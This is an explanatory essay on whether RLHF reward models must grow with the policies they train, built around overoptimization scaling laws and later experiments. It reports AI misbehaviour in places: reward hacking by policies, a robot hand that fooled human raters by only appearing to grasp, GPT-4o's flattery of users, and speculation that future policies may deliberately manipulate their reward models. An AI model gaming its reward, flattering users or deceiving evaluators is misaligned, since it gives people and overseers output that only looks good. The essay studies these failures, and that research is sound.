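# Whether reward models must grow in step with the policies they train

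## What it would mean for a reward model to grow in step with its policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on tasks for which nobody can write down a formula for success. People compare pieces of the system's output, and a neural network called the reward model learns to predict their choices. The system, called the policy, then trains to score well with the reward model. Developers of chat assistants use RLHF and some newer related methods to turn a language model that only continues text into one that answers questions.

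Researchers measure the size of both the policy and the reward model in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A developer who builds a larger policy has to decide whether to build a larger reward model too, and how much larger. One view is that the two must grow together, because otherwise a stronger policy will find and exploit the errors of a small reward model. This view is plausible, but it combines several separate claims.

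### From comparisons to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the procedure to Atari games and simulated robots. A contractor watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, which took three to five seconds. A network learned to predict these choices, and the policy trained on the network's scores. The network was needed because reinforcement learning can require thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to watch. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach the system a backflip.

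The reward model assigns a number $r(x,y)$ to each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts two such numbers into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The predicted probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$,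 which is about 0.05 when the model gave the person's choice a 95% chance and about 3 when it gave that choice a 5% chance.

A chatbot's reward model usually starts out as a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the common design, in which a small layer added to the language model produces a single score. The developer can choose a language model of any size for this, regardless of the policy's size.

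Next comes the policy. It writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the learning algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A frozen copy of the starting policy runs alongside and serves to measure how far the policy has drifted. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, give the objective in one line:

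$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen copy, and the second term is the KL divergence between them. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically. At 1 nat (the unit for natural logarithms), the policy's typical answer is about 2.7 times as likely as it was before training. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily the policy is penalized for drifting from the frozen copy.

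A developer can also optimize against a reward model without further training by using best-of-n sampling, in which the starting policy writes $n$ answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate the resulting KL divergence from the starting policy as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This is 1.8 nats for sixteen answers, about 6 for a thousand and about 10 for sixty thousand. Best-of-n is convenient for experiments because the amount of optimization is known. However, Gao and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable effect, so KL divergence is a fair measure of optimization only within one method.

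### When the score and the quality part ways

The reward model's score is called a proxy reward because it stands in for what people actually want. Checking whether a rising proxy reward reflects rising quality requires a second score that the policy never trains on, called the gold reward. Asking people for this score at every step would be too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimized the policy against a proxy and scored the result with both models. The proxy reward kept climbing, but the gold reward rose to a peak and then fell with further training, and training past that peak is called overoptimization.

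Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones. An overoptimized policy also gets high proxy scores on new prompts, but those scores no longer reflect how well it meets the goal.

OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and withdrew the update three days later because the model had begun to endorse nearly anything users told it. When one user reported feeling like both a god and a prophet, the model called this "incredibly powerful". Lambert's course lecture *Lecture 9*, which is based on OpenAI's own account, explains that the update had added a reward model built on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this signal overpowered the main rewards. The new version did well on offline benchmarks, and test users preferred it. Some expert testers felt something was off, but no evaluation measured flattery.

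A larger reward model might not have prevented this, because a policy can go wrong through two different gaps. The first is between the labels and the reward model trained on them. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will then write answers far longer than is useful (Gao and colleagues report seeing very long answers of this kind in other experiments). A better reward model can narrow this gap. The second is between the labels and what people really want. Christiano and colleagues describe a robot hand that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball, which fooled the people watching. A larger reward model would have reproduced the viewers' mistake more exactly. If users click thumbs-up on flattery, the GPT-4o episode was at least partly caused by this second gap. Gao and colleagues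 state that their set-up leaves out the second gap, and the argument about reward model size also concerns the first.

A grader is anything that supplies the reward. Some graders are networks that return one number, but a generative reward model is a language model that writes its verdict as text. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, distinguish Answer-Only models, which immediately name the better of two answers, from Thinking models, which write out their reasoning first. A Thinking model uses more computation per verdict than an Answer-Only model with the same number of parameters, so parameter count is an incomplete measure of a grader's strength.

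A programmatic verifier is a program that decides the reward without any learned model, such as a unit test for code or a check of the final answer to a mathematics problem. It has no parameters, so the question of growth does not arise. Wang and colleagues point out that its drawback is narrowness. A correct final answer gets full reward even if the reasoning before it is invented, and there is nothing to check in a short story or a piece of advice.

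### The size ratio and the growth exponent

The size ratio is the reward model's parameter count divided by the policy's. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues paired a policy of 1.2 billion parameters with reward models of 3 million to 3 billion, so the ratio ranged from 0.0025 to 2.5. Raychev and colleagues trained a policy of 4 billion parameters with judges of 0.6 to 14 billion, so their ratio ranged from 0.15 to 3.5.

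A single ratio describes one training run and contains no information about growth. For that, let $P$ be the size of the policy and $R$ the size of the reward model, and suppose that

$$R = c\,P^{\,g}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \frac{R}{P} = c\,P^{\,g-1}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $g$ is the growth exponent. The table shows what different values of $g$ imply when the policy becomes 100 times larger.

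| Growth exponent | Reward model | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|
| g = 0 (fixed) | stays the same | falls 100-fold |
| g = 0.5 (grows more slowly than the policy) | grows 10-fold | falls tenfold |
| g = 1 (grows in step) | grows 100-fold | stays the same |
| g = 1.5 (grows faster than the policy) | grows 1,000-fold | rises tenfold |

A developer might start with a policy and a reward model of 1 billion parameters each, then move to a policy of 100 billion. With $g = 0.5$, the new reward model has 10 billion parameters, ten times as many as the old one but only a tenth as many as the new policy.

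A reward model can grow in step with its policy without being the same size. If it always has a tenth of the policy's parameters, then $g = 1$. A reward model that is larger than its policy today can still have $g = 0.5$, in which case the policy will overtake it as they grow.

Two exponents are also easy to confuse. One describes what developers do, and we can compute it from two pairs of models as $g = \log(R_2/R_1) / \log(P_2/P_1)$, where $R$ is reward model size and $P$ is policy size. The other describes what good training requires, and measuring it means finding the smallest adequate reward model at each of several policy sizes. Gao and colleagues varied the reward model while the policy stayed at 1.2 billion parameters, and they note that Bai and colleagues had enlarged the two together in an earlier study from 2022. Neither design alone is enough to measure the exponent that training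 requires.

### The argument in five premises

The case for growth in step rests on five premises:

1. Training against a fixed reward model eventually lowers true quality.
2. A larger reward model postpones this decline.
3. Larger or longer-trained policies need the postponement.
4. Nothing cheaper than size provides it.
5. The growth needed is proportional to the growth of the policy, not slower.

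If all five hold, the reward model must grow in step with the policy, that is, with $g = 1$.

The word "eventually" in the first premise matters because the decline could begin later than any training run a developer would want. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, write that performance can "plateau or degrade" beyond a certain KL budget, and a plateau is a much milder problem than a decline. When Raychev and colleagues loosened the constraint that keeps the policy close to its starting point, gold ratings improved overall across the range they tested, with no sign of the predicted decline. Experiments by Gao and colleagues directly support the second premise, and their scaling formulas quantify the postponement.

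The third premise makes two claims, one stronger than the other. Longer training moves a policy further from its starting point, so if the first premise holds, the need for postponement follows almost directly. It is less obvious that a larger policy needs postponement at the same amount of optimization. Wang and colleagues expect exploitation to worsen as policies become more capable, but Lambert lists larger policies among the remedies for overoptimization because they have room to gain reward while staying close to where they started. Experimental results also conflict. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. Raychev and colleagues found that, under a Thinking judge of fixed size, their largest policy peaked after about 130 training steps and the next largest after about 320.

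A developer who wants a more robust scorer could also buy more labels, combine several reward models or collect fresh comparisons while the policy trains. Christiano and colleagues found that fresh comparisons kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. If any substitute works as well as a larger reward model and costs less, the fourth premise is false and the argument fails, even if the other premises are true.

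The fifth premise is easy to overlook because the first four already seem to establish the conclusion. Let $K(R)$ be the amount of optimization that a reward model with $R$ parameters can withstand before the gold reward starts to fall, and let $N(P)$ be the amount that a policy with $P$ parameters will undergo. By the first premise, good training requires $K(R) \geq N(P)$. By the second, $K$ rises with $R$, and by the third, $N$ rises with $P$. The fourth rules out other ways of raising $K$, so $R$ must eventually rise as $P$ rises. How fast it must rise depends on the shapes of the two curves, which the first four premises don't specify.

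Suppose that $K$ grows as $R^{a}$ and $N$ as $P^{b}$. The smallest adequate reward model then grows as $P^{\,b/a}$, so the required exponent is $g = b/a$. With the invented values $a = 1/2$ and $b = 1/4$, a policy that becomes 100 times larger undergoes about 3.2 times as much optimization, and a reward model 10 times larger can withstand it. The first four premises are all true in this example, yet $g$ is only 0.5 and the ratio of reward model size to policy size falls tenfold. The reward model must grow in step with the policy if $a = b$, and faster than the policy if $b$ exceeds $a$. If larger policies need no extra optimization, then $b = 0$ and the reward model can stay the same size. The curves also need not be powers. If $K$ rose only with the logarithm of $R$ while $N$ rose as a power of $P$, no constant exponent would be enough, and the reward model would have to grow at an ever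 faster rate.

Without the fifth premise, the conclusion is only that the reward model must grow. The claim that it must grow in step with the policy needs its own evidence. Raychev and colleagues found that judges larger than the policy still improve it, but this finding doesn't provide that evidence, because a gain from extra size is compatible with any of these exponents.

### A second question, about compute

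The growth exponent alone does not determine whether teaching or applying human preferences takes a constant or shrinking share of training compute. That share also depends on how many answers the reward model scores and how much of the training runs without it.

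## How much more optimization a larger reward model withstands

In October 2022, Gao and colleagues published the first systematic measurement of how far a developer can optimize against a reward model before quality falls, and how that limit changes with the reward model's size. Their experiments are the main evidence that training against a fixed reward model eventually lowers true quality and that a larger reward model postpones the decline. The results support both claims within the range they tested, but they are much weaker evidence of how much a larger reward model would postpone the decline at today's model sizes.

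### The experiment

The 1.2-billion-parameter policy and the reward models all came from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 family of language models. Gao and colleagues first trained the policy on human-written demonstrations, as OpenAI had done for InstructGPT, an early model that followed instructions. The 6-billion-parameter gold model was a reward model from the InstructGPT project.

For each comparison, the policy wrote two answers to the same prompt, and the researchers always marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained each proxy on 90,000 comparisons and held back another 10,000 for testing. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers also trained two smaller ones but left them out; these did little better than chance and did not fit the trend.

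Only the differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful, so the researchers shifted each model's scores to make the starting policy average zero. They also scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gold reward of 1.5 means that the policy's answers score, on average, 1.5 standard deviations higher than before optimization.

They optimized with best-of-n and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in many small steps. In the main PPO runs they set the penalty for drifting from the starting policy to zero. When they did use a penalty, it raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence without changing the gold reward, so it had the same effect as stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

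One prompt in the paper's appendix was "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and a proxy with 12 million parameters chose among the policy's answers. With a single answer, the result was a ramble about mussels. From ten answers, the proxy chose "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the gold model scored at 0.48. From a hundred, it chose a description of a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model scored at −0.34. From 30,000, it chose a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, slightly above the sponge. Results on single prompts are this erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

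### Two formulas for the rise and fall

For small changes to a policy, KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. Gao and colleagues therefore worked with its square root, $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, and found that two short formulas described the gold reward $R$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the curves to data and take different values for the two methods. (Here $R$ is a reward, and $a$ and $b$ are unrelated to the exponents in the earlier discussion of growth.)

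In the best-of-n formula, $a$ is the initial rate at which the gold reward rises per unit of $d$, and $b$ measures how quickly that rate falls as $d$ increases. If $b$ were zero, the gold reward would keep rising linearly with $d$. In the reinforcement learning formula, the rate falls more slowly because $\log d$ grows more slowly than $d$. There, $a$ is the gold reward at a divergence of 1 nat, where $\log d = 0$.

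Aouad and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why the gold reward should start out in proportion to $d$. Suppose that the gold scores of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the starting policy picks among them without regard to reward. They prove that a policy with divergence $K$ gains at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every $t > 0$. This bound is tightest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, or about $1.41\,\sigma d$. Best-of-n with a perfect reward model comes close to this bound when $n$ is large, since the best of $n$ normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average. With gold scores scaled to $\sigma = 1$, $a$ should therefore not exceed about 1.41 for best-of-n, and errors in the reward model push it lower.

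Gao and colleagues kept the policy and the number of comparisons fixed, varied the size of the proxy reward model, and fitted a curve with coefficients $a$ and $b$ for each proxy. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and $b$ fell as the proxy grew. For reinforcement learning, the same value of $a$ fit proxies of every size, so only $b$ varied with size.

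A formula with two free coefficients can fit many curves, so the best evidence for it is a successful prediction. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats. The formula held when they extended the experiment to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. They also fitted the reinforcement learning formula to the early part of its curves and checked it against the later part, but this is a weaker test because they had chosen the formula after seeing the complete curves.

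The reinforcement learning formula also fails at small distances. Its slope becomes infinite as $d$ approaches zero, which no real training run could match. Below 1 nat, $\log d$ is negative, so with a constant $a$ the formula ranks a larger reward model below a smaller one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the infinite slope. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ removed it but made the extrapolations substantially worse. Replacing $\log d$ with a power of $d$ added a third coefficient, and the best-fitting powers were so small that the curve was still nearly logarithmic. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

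### Where the peak lies

The formulas give the location and height of the peak. For best-of-n, the gold reward stops rising where its derivative is zero:

$$a - 2bd = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R^* = d^*(a - b\,d^*) = \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

For reinforcement learning, the derivative of $d\log d$ is $\log d + 1$, so

$$a - b\log d - b = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\,a/b - 1}, \qquad R^* = d^*(a - b\log d^*) = b\,d^*$$

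The last step works because $\log d^* = a/b - 1$, which reduces the bracket to $b$. Squaring $d^*$ gives the KL divergence at the peak, in nats. (A caption in the paper's appendix gives $a/(2b)$ as the maximum gold score for best-of-n, but that expression is the peak's location.)

Suppose that for best-of-n, $a = 1$ and a larger reward model lowers $b$ from 0.20 to 0.15. These numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and don't come from the experiments. The peak moves from 6.25 to 11.1 nats, or from about 1,400 answers per prompt to about 180,000, and its height rises from 1.25 to 1.67. The table shows both reward models at these two amounts of optimization.

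| Reward model | Gold reward at n ≈ 1,400 | Gold reward at n ≈ 180,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller (b = 0.20) | 1.25 (peak) | 1.11 |
| Larger (b = 0.15) | 1.56 | 1.67 (peak) |

A developer who switches to the larger reward model and changes nothing else gains 0.31. Optimizing further, to the new peak, adds only another 0.10 and takes about 130 times as many answers. In this example, most of the benefit of a larger reward model comes from getting more out of the same amount of optimization, rather than from withstanding more of it.

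The extra answers would also take a lot of computing time. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that writing and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, 180,000 answers per prompt would take about 10,000 hours.

Reinforcement learning behaves differently. Let $a = 1$ again, and let $b$ fall by the same quarter, from 0.40 to 0.30 (also invented values). The peak moves from 20 to 106 nats, and its height rises from 1.8 to 3.1. At 106 nats, the smaller reward model would give a gold reward of only 0.7, so a developer who plans to train that far has a strong reason to use the larger one. The extra distance also takes less additional compute than with best-of-n. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the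 square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Training to 106 nats instead of 20 multiplies $d$, and therefore the number of steps, by about 2.3.

KL figures are not comparable across the two methods, but the methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two rewards but reached a higher peak gold reward.

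The formulas also show how much reward is lost by missing the peak. If $u$ is the distance travelled as a multiple of $d^*$, the fraction of the peak reward that remains is $u(2-u)$ for best-of-n and $u(1-\log u)$ for reinforcement learning. Neither fraction depends on $a$ or $b$. Going 20% too far loses 4% of the gain for best-of-n and 2% for reinforcement learning. Going twice as far as the peak, which is four times the KL divergence, wipes out the whole gain for best-of-n and leaves 61% of it for reinforcement learning. The decline is gradual enough that a developer with a rough estimate of the peak does not need to stop exactly there.

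### What each further step costs

A logarithmic trend means that every tenfold increase in the reward model's size lowers $b$ by the same amount. Going from 3 million to 30 million parameters lowers $b$ as much as going from 300 million to 3 billion, although the second step adds a hundred times as many parameters.

At a fixed distance $d$, both formulas for the gold reward are linear in $a$ and $b$. If these coefficients follow the logarithm of the reward model's size, so does the gold reward at that distance, and each tenfold increase in size adds the same amount. Scoring an answer takes computation roughly in proportion to parameter count, so each equal gain requires about ten times as much computation per answer as the one before it. Coste and colleagues point out that training a larger reward model also requires a larger pretraining run, unless somebody has already done one.

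The peak's location follows a different pattern. We can extend the best-of-n example by assuming that each tenfold increase in reward model size lowers $b$ by 0.05 while $a$ stays at 1. This rate is also invented.

| Reward model size | b | Peak (nats) | Gold reward at the peak | Gold reward at 6.25 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.20 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 10× | 0.15 | 11.1 | 1.67 | 1.56 |
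| 100× | 0.10 | 25 | 2.5 | 1.88 |
| 1,000× | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 2.19 |

The last column rises by equal steps of 0.31, while the peak moves to higher KL divergence by growing factors. A reward model ten times larger withstands 1.8 times as much KL divergence from the first row to the second, and four times as much from the third to the fourth. However, a best-of-n peak at 25 nats would require about 200 billion answers per prompt. No developer would sample that many, so the practical gain for best-of-n is the slow rise in the last column. The shift in the peak matters more for reinforcement learning, which can reach much higher KL divergence.

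Between the first two rows of the table, the amount of optimization a reward model withstands grows as its size to the power 0.25. If the amount of optimization policies undergo also grew as their size to the power 0.25, the reward model would have to grow in step with the policy. Between the last two rows the power is 0.6, and the reward model could then grow much more slowly than the policy. A logarithmic trend in $b$ is therefore compatible with both outcomes. Which one occurs depends on the values of the coefficients and on how much optimization larger policies undergo.

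The trend also cannot continue indefinitely. If it held for one more row of the table, $b$ would reach zero and the formula would have no peak, implying that the reward model could not be overoptimized. Either $b$ starts falling more slowly at some point or the formula stops working. The experiments ended at 3 billion parameters, so they don't show which happens.

### Which errors a larger reward model removes

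Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Gao and colleagues interpret their coefficients using Manheim and Garrabrant's (2018) taxonomy, which divides the effect into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial kinds.

The regressional kind comes from noise. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus an independent random error. An answer with a very high proxy score then probably has a high gold score and also a lucky error, so its gold score will tend to be lower than the proxy suggests. If both parts are normally distributed and centred on zero, the expected gold score of an answer with proxy score $\hat{x}$ is

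$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

where $X$ is the gold score and $Z$ is the error. If the error has a third of the variance of the gold score, the fraction is 0.75, and an answer with a proxy score of 4 has an expected gold score of 3. Optimization is less productive than it seems, but it never becomes harmful, because the expected gold score always rises with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues assign this effect to $a$. The proxy reward rises roughly in a straight line with $d$, and the amount by which $a$ falls short of that line's slope measures the loss to noise.

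Noise of this kind cannot explain a falling gold reward, so $b$ must have another cause. The researchers attribute it mostly to the extremal kind, in which optimization pushes the policy towards answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may keep giving higher scores as answers grow excessively long. If so, $b$ falls with size because larger reward models score unfamiliar answers more reliably. Since $a$ did not change with reward model size in reinforcement learning, a larger reward model helps a PPO-trained policy mainly once the policy has moved far from its starting point.

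*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a consistent result in methods that train the policy directly on the recorded comparisons, without a separate reward model. Models with less capacity relied more heavily on simple features such as length. However, correcting the training objective for length did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse, so length cannot be the only feature responsible.

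Causal Goodhart arises when two things are correlated but neither causes the other. For example, longer answers may be better only because informative answers tend to be long, and selecting for length would then add words but no information. Gao and colleagues expect this to resemble regressional Goodhart in their data. Adversarial Goodhart, in which the policy deliberately manipulates the reward model, does not appear in their results. They attribute its absence to their models being too weak to attempt it.

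Assigning causes to the coefficients is an interpretation that no experiment tested separately. When Gao and colleagues presented the work on LessWrong, an online forum, one commenter doubted that Goodhart effects would separate neatly into the terms of a formula. According to the reply, part of the regressional effect can be separated cleanly, but "the rest is a bit blurry". The measured fall in $b$ doesn't depend on this interpretation, but the hope that larger reward models will keep becoming more robust relies on it.

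### Later tests with other models

Coste and colleagues repeated the design with openly available models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their gold model had 7 billion, and their proxies had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion. Because human annotators typically agree with one another on only 60–75% of comparisons, the researchers deliberately mislabelled 25% of the training data. The final gold reward was still higher with larger proxies, under both best-of-n and PPO. Policies trained against the largest proxy improved more slowly, and the researchers trained them for 6,000 steps instead of the usual 3,000. A larger reward model can therefore require longer training as well as more computation for scoring.

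Their results on the drift penalty differ somewhat from the earlier finding that a penalty only amounts to early stopping. With a single reward model and noisy labels, a penalty weight of 0.2 eliminated overoptimization but significantly reduced final performance. In both studies, the penalty gave a single reward model no benefit without a drawback.

The exact shape of the decline is less certain than its existence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* used the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers as its gold reward, and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted well, with half the error of a curve quadratic in KL divergence. But a curve quadratic in $d$, which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The choice between these two matters for extrapolation because they agree near the peak and then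 separate quickly. At twice the peak distance, the curve quadratic in $d$ leaves no gain, while the reinforcement learning formula leaves more than half.

Aouad and colleagues question whether a decline is inevitable. In their theory, the best attainable gold reward rises with the square root of KL divergence until the information in the comparisons runs out, and then levels off. This ceiling applies to any method that learns only from those comparisons, so in their model a larger reward model can't raise it. They report that, in tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, their formula explained 97–99% of the variation. The theorem describes the best reward a well-constructed procedure can attain, so it doesn't contradict the declines in other experiments. A developer who keeps optimizing against an ordinary reward model can still end up below the ceiling.

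In one of the most recent experiments, Raychev and colleagues used a Thinking judge with 4 billion parameters to train a policy of the same size to write stories. The policy's gold Elo rating rose to 803, then fell to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of a policy whose judge had received no special training. Matching the judge's size to the policy's therefore did not prevent a decline. Judges of the same size also gave very different peaks, since an Answer-Only judge with 4 billion parameters brought its policy to 961. Making the judge larger than the policy clearly helped with Answer-Only judges, but the benefit was less regular with Thinking judges. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so the contrast cannot be attributed to written reasoning alone.

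### How far the 2022 measurements reach

The gold model in the 2022 experiments is itself a reward model from the same family as the proxies, and its preference for the pothole over the sponge suggests that it has its own errors. In the version they published in 2023, Gao and colleagues added a warning that their method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model's size. Their largest proxy had half as many parameters as the gold model. If the warning is right, the measured decline is too mild, especially for the largest proxies, and some of the apparent benefit of size comes from the proxy's growing resemblance to the gold model. That part of the benefit would not appear if people supplied the labels. Larger proxies probably do withstand more optimization, since Coste and colleagues found the same trend with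 a gold model more than five times the size of their largest proxy, but the 2022 experiments may overstate how much size helps.

The reward models measured span a thousandfold range of sizes, but the largest has only 3 billion parameters. If the logarithmic trend held up to 3 trillion parameters, that second thousandfold increase would lower $b$ by the same amount as the first. Suppose $b$ had halved between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. It would then reach zero at 3 trillion, which is hard to believe, so a prediction for very large reward models needs data from larger ones. Almost all the measurements also come from a single kind of task, following written instructions. Gao and colleagues mention visually similar results in WebGPT, where a model answers questions with the help of a web browser, but they did not fit the formulas there.

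The most serious omission from the 2022 experiments is policies that deliberately manipulate their reward model. The policies tested used trial and error to find outputs that the reward model overrated, and such outputs became rarer as the reward model grew. A policy that could work out what its reward model overlooks might find the remaining ones directly, however rare they were. Gao and colleagues expect that AI systems may one day be able to do this, possibly with an abrupt change in behaviour, and advise caution about extrapolating their formulas to such systems.

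## What happens when the policy grows as well

Most of the experiments so far kept the policy at one size and varied the reward model. But reward models need to grow in step with policies only if larger policies need more robust reward models. A larger policy might start to decline after moving a shorter distance from its starting point, or it might cover the same distance in fewer training steps. It might also decline no sooner but gain less, because a small reward model can do little to improve it.

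### Two policies against one reward model

Gao and colleagues optimized two policies, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, although they had expected the larger policy to overoptimize substantially faster. The gap between the proxy and gold rewards, which they treat as a sign of how far a policy exploits its reward model, was also almost the same. They saw similar results with a 3-billion-parameter reward model. Moving to the larger policy cut the ratio of reward model size to policy size fivefold, from 0.01 to 0.002 with the small reward model and from 2.5 to 0.5 with the large one, but in neither case did the gold reward start to decline at a noticeably smaller KL divergence.

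The larger policy also had a lower KL divergence than the smaller one after the same number of PPO steps. If this pattern held at every size, larger policies would undergo no extra optimization, and the reward model could stay the same size as they grew.

However, the 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training, most visibly under best-of-n. It started with a higher gold reward and rose by a smaller amount. One possible reason comes from the standard RLHF objective. The policy that maximizes it is

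$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that depends on its score. When these adjustments are small, the average reward rises by about $s\sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the reward across the starting policy's answers. At a divergence of 0.1 nats, a policy with $s = 1$ gains about 0.45, and a policy with $s = 0.5$ gains about 0.22. If a larger policy already answers most prompts well, its answers differ less in quality, and training has less to gain by favouring the better ones.

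This can't be the whole explanation, because a narrower spread of quality should also shrink the gap between proxy and gold rewards, and the gap hardly changed. Gao and colleagues suggest a related idea, comparing RLHF to Bayesian inference with the starting policy as the prior. They propose that a larger policy only models the human demonstrations more accurately.

Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, and they acknowledge that a closer look might reveal trends they missed. If the optimization a policy undergoes grew as its size to the power 0.1, a policy five times larger would undergo only 17% more, which is easy to miss on a graph, but a policy a thousand times larger would undergo about twice as much.

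### Stories judged by models of five sizes

Raychev and colleagues varied both networks over a wider range of sizes, using models from the Qwen3 family. They chose creative writing because no program can check whether a story is good. They started with stories from Reddit, where readers vote on stories that different people have written for the same prompt. They trained a gold judge with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of these stories to pick the story with more votes, and its choice matched the votes on 79% of 1,000 other pairs. They then used the gold judge to label about 21,800 pairs, and trained smaller judges of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on those labels.

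The Answer-Only judges learned directly from the gold judge's verdicts, while the Thinking judges learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct verdict. Each judge then trained a policy of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. At every step the policy wrote two stories per prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders to reduce bias towards either position. If the two verdicts cancelled out, the trainer discarded the pair. Otherwise it made the preferred story more likely relative to the other.

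Every ten steps, the researchers sampled stories from the policy, had the gold judge compare them, and turned the results into Elo ratings. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons, and a 200-point lead to about 76%. Ratings are only comparable within one set of competitors, which the researchers call an arena. Each rating below is the average of a run's five best checkpoints. These ratings come from one arena that contains all the main runs, so they are higher than the 803 and 961 that similar runs received in a smaller arena.

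| Policy | Judge | Answer-Only judge | Thinking judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 1,467 | 1,326 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 1,513 | 1,488 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 1,630 | 1,437 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 1,645 | 1,402 |

Among Answer-Only judges, the 14-billion-parameter judge produced the best 4-billion-parameter policy, although it was more than three times the policy's size. Among Thinking judges, the 8-billion judge did slightly better than the 14-billion one.

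Doubling the policy from 4 to 8 billion parameters added 178 rating points under a 4-billion Answer-Only judge but only about 76 under a 4-billion Thinking judge. Under the Answer-Only judge, larger policies reached higher ratings throughout the range. The 8-billion policy reached its highest rating at step 450 of about 460, so it showed no sign of an early decline. Under the Thinking judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, but the 4-billion policy peaked at about step 320 and the 8-billion policy at about step 130.

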